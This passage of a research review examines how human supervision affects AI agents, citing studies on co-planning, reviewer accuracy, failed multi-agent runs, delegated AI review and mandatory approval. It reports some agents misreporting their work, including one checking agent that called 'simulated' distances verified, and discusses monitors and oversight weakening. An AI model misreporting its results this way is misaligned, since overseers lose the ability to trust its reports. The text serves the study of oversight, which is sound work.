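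Mozannar and colleagues measured how a simulated user affected Magentic-UI, the co-planning prototype. They used 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, files and calculation. The agents ran on GPT-4o.

| Who supervised | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 30.3% |
| A more capable model, o4-mini | 42.6% |
| GPT-4o with a human-written plan for solving the task | 51.9% |

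The gain involved more help from the user with the plan than answers to the agents' requests, which came in only 10% of tasks. This user also commented on the agents' plans, and it supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks because the agents hadn't given one. It sometimes revealed the answer by accident too.

Running the agents themselves on o4-mini, with no user, seems to have helped about as much as adding a more capable supervisor. They scored 42.5%, though on a different set of GAIA questions, so the results aren't strictly comparable. The supervisor with information that the agents lacked did better than either of these setups.

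Developers have since replaced all the models in these two studies. Current agents can finish more of this work alone, so a person has fewer failures to prevent, but they may also be better at using a person's advice.

### Pairs compared with the better partner

A much larger body of research compares people, AI systems and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

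People and AI working together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from one experiment show the difference. The AI was right 73% of the time on each, and people worked with it the same way.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
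| Identify birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. Someone who struggles to recognise a fake review has little basis for judging when the AI is wrong. In over 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does with an agent's finished work.

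The type of task mattered too. Pairs did worse than the better partner alone when they chose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (*g* = 0.19), but it came from only 34 results and could be due to chance.

Most of those experiments predate current AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find 420 eligible papers and extract the results, and found the same pattern. Pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, they did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain.

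Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this division of work may not be the cause, but it fits the customer report well. The analyst could decide what "top" means and leave the queries to the agent, instead of both of them judging the same ranking.

These averages don't translate directly into advice about agents. Someone choosing between a person and an AI may not know beforehand which is better. Whether a hotel review is fake also doesn't depend on what the person wants, unlike the right ranking of customers. The analyses are therefore better evidence about checking an agent's work than about telling it what to do.

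### How a reviewer can make good work worse

Review can lower accuracy because a reviewer makes two kinds of mistakes. They miss some wrong results, and they overrule some right ones. Let $a$ be the share of results the agent gets right, $c$ the share of wrong results the reviewer corrects, and $o$ the share of right results the reviewer spoils. Then

$$\text{accuracy after review} = a(1-o) + (1-a)c$$

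and review raises accuracy only when $(1-a)c > ao$.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer corrects half of the wrong results and spoils 8% of the right ones. As the agents improve, the same reviewer has fewer wrong results to correct and more right ones to spoil.

| Agent alone | Corrected, per 100 | Spoiled, per 100 | After review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 4.8 | 75.2% |
| 80% | 10 | 6.4 | 83.6% |
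| 90% | 5 | 7.2 | 87.8% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 7.6 | 89.9% |

The reviewer is as good in the last row as in the first, but the better agent leaves fewer errors to fix and more correct results that the reviewer could wrongly change. Review starts to lower accuracy once the agent is right more than about 86% of the time.

That point comes sooner when we include the reviewer's time. If a wrong report takes 60 minutes to fix, as in the earlier example about questions, and a review takes 5 minutes, the review has to raise accuracy by more than 8.3 percentage points to save time. This reviewer achieves that only when the agent is right less than about 72% of the time. A smaller improvement would be enough if a mistake were far more expensive, but a review that lowers accuracy isn't justified however much money is at stake.

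### Supplying intent and checking the work

Supervision can improve a result if the person knows something the agent doesn't, or recognises errors that the agent misses. One of these advantages will probably last longer than the other.

The analyst who meant revenue has the first kind of advantage. They will rarely be wrong about what they meant, so they can correct an agent that ranks by orders instead of revenue with little risk of making a good ranking worse. A more capable agent may find more clues in the company's files, but only the analyst can settle the matter if the files don't. In a 12-person study of Magentic-UI, Mozannar and colleagues found that participants often edited the agent's plan, usually to add subjective preferences.

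Checking a database query is different, because the agent may already be better at it than the analyst. People in the Python experiment left most of the silent defects in place, even though the functions were short. As agents improve, their remaining mistakes may also be harder for people to recognise. A specialist can still add a great deal, but human review gives less and less assurance unless the reviewer is good at the particular check.

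Research on failed runs gives another reason to supply intent early. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs, nearly all from two systems in which several agents work together. In the 88 runs from those two systems, the error that led to the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through. In 13 of the 95 runs, the error was present from the start, usually because a managing agent had passed on a garbled or different version of the task.

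The evidence needed to catch the error was often in the record. In 68 runs, evidence contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed, but the agents ignored it in 60 of them. Some agents acknowledged the problem and carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Wang and colleagues also assessed which safeguards could have caught each error:

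| Safeguard | Runs in which it could have caught the error |
|---|---|
| A separate AI judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| Requirements and limits fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment again | 43% |
| Human review | 33% |

The person's knowledge of the task matters most when settling the requirements at the start. But Claude judged which safeguards would have worked by reading the runs, and nobody reran the agents to check. The sample also includes only failures, so it can't show how often the same safeguards would have disrupted a good run.

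### Sharing supervision with other agents

Many developers already leave part of the checking to other agents. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) draws on observations of 19 experienced developers at work and an analysis of 102 Reddit discussions. Developers delegated review more than any other part of supervision. Some used reviewers from several AI companies, believing that each model misses different things. Others gave each reviewer one job, such as security or missing tests, because a reviewer told to look for everything tended to give generic advice.

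People often did the final review themselves, after agents had removed the obvious mistakes. They also made small edits themselves when these were quicker to make than to describe. One developer periodically rewrote a risky function without the agent to stay familiar with the code. Park and colleagues described how developers work but didn't measure whether any of these arrangements produced better software.

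A reviewing agent can fail without anyone noticing. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman with no formal training in software engineering who used agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice. One agent wrote the code and others reviewed it. She tried each change on a private copy of the system, and nothing reached the live version without her approval.

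Several of the automated checks misled her:

- Monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so missing checks disappeared.
- A monitor mistook a long-running job for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the service.

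She responded by deliberately recreating a fault to see whether the check would catch it. This is a good habit for anyone who can't read the code, because it gives them evidence of what the reviewer can detect instead of leaving them to trust it. We can't tell from this case whether her system had fewer defects than it would have had otherwise. The reviewing agents also came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have shared its blind spots.

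### When output doubles

At company scale, the time people have for review becomes the limit. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them to double their output with AI. Output, measured in pull requests (proposed sets of code changes), rose from an average of 21.2 per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In the paper's main estimate, the developers' own AI use accounts for a 46% increase.

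| | Before or early in the period | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of changes per reviewer doubled, but the share that developers later reversed and the rate of fixes after release into the shared code stayed about the same. This is evidence that a company can reduce human review without an obvious loss of quality. But He and colleagues had no comparison group in which people kept reviewing as before, and AI reviewers were taking over much of the checking. The reversal rate also doesn't count problems that developers never noticed.

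The trend extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers were leaving 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024. The rate also fell for changes with no detectable AI use, to 46% of the early-2024 level.

Writing code faster doesn't guarantee that software ships faster. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) reports a study of more than 700 firms in which agents increased the amount of code but not of software shipped. A French article, *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, attributes the same finding to a bottleneck in human review, with review times up 49%. If review is the bottleneck, a check that finds few problems still delays all the work waiting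 behind it.

People remain heavily involved in the work. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* The figure combines steering with contributing, so it doesn't measure how often people supplied a goal, corrected a mistake or wrote code. It is compatible with the decline in review, since people can direct most of the work while checking less of the output.

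### The dispute over mandatory approval

If people's attention is limited, a rule requiring them to approve every action may waste it. Anthropic argues that such rules add friction without necessarily adding safety. Claude Code users' 93% approval rate supports the claim about friction, and the test in which the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did supports the claim about safety.

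That evidence has limits. Anthropic sells agents and benefits if they need fewer approvals, and it acknowledges that careful manual approval is arguably safer than its classifier. A comparison with inattentive people is realistic for everyday coding, but it doesn't show how well a trained reviewer could judge a few high-stakes actions.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's warning about fading skills to people who supervise agents, and argue that relying on agents also weakens supervisors' judgement. They add that if tired people approve fluent, reassuring summaries and developers train models on those approvals, later models may produce even more work that is easy to approve without thinking.

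Their remedies include:

- *Deciding first.* The person records their own view before seeing the agent's. The analyst might write down five customers they expect near the top.
- *Reviewing in batches.* The agent finishes a logical unit of work, then shows all of its changes together.
- *Planted errors.* The organisation inserts known mistakes into an agent's work and counts how many the reviewer catches.
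- *Practice without AI.* People regularly do the underlying task themselves.
- *Better working conditions.* Organisations schedule breaks, rotate reviewers and stop rewarding them for approving more work.

Mitchell and colleagues draw on decades of automation research and on newer findings, including reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The automation research makes loss of skill a serious concern, but an essay experiment is weak evidence about someone supervising an agent. The feedback loop they predict is plausible, but they didn't test it, nor did they test the remedies on people supervising agents.

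They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that a search engine returns pages to evaluate while an agent takes actions. They partly accept that better tools would help, but argue that no interface can fix fatigue or make an unqualified person able to judge. They also admit that their proposals have drawbacks, since measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and people may dislike systems that make them think harder.

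The two sides disagree less about approval prompts than their conclusions suggest. Mitchell and colleagues also think constant prompts cause fatigue, and want people to decide only where human judgement is needed. The harder disagreement is over whether someone who steps in occasionally will recognise trouble. Anthropic's approach depends on this, but Mitchell and colleagues doubt it will happen unless employers give people time to practise.

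Planting errors in the work under review could help settle this by measuring $c$, the share of mistakes a reviewer corrects. Including work known to be correct would measure $o$, the share of good work the reviewer spoils. An approval log can't provide either number, because an expert who checked every query and someone who clicked "allow" without reading would leave the same record. A company could use both measurements to compare reviewers after a month and after a year of working with agents, and to see whether practice without AI makes a difference.
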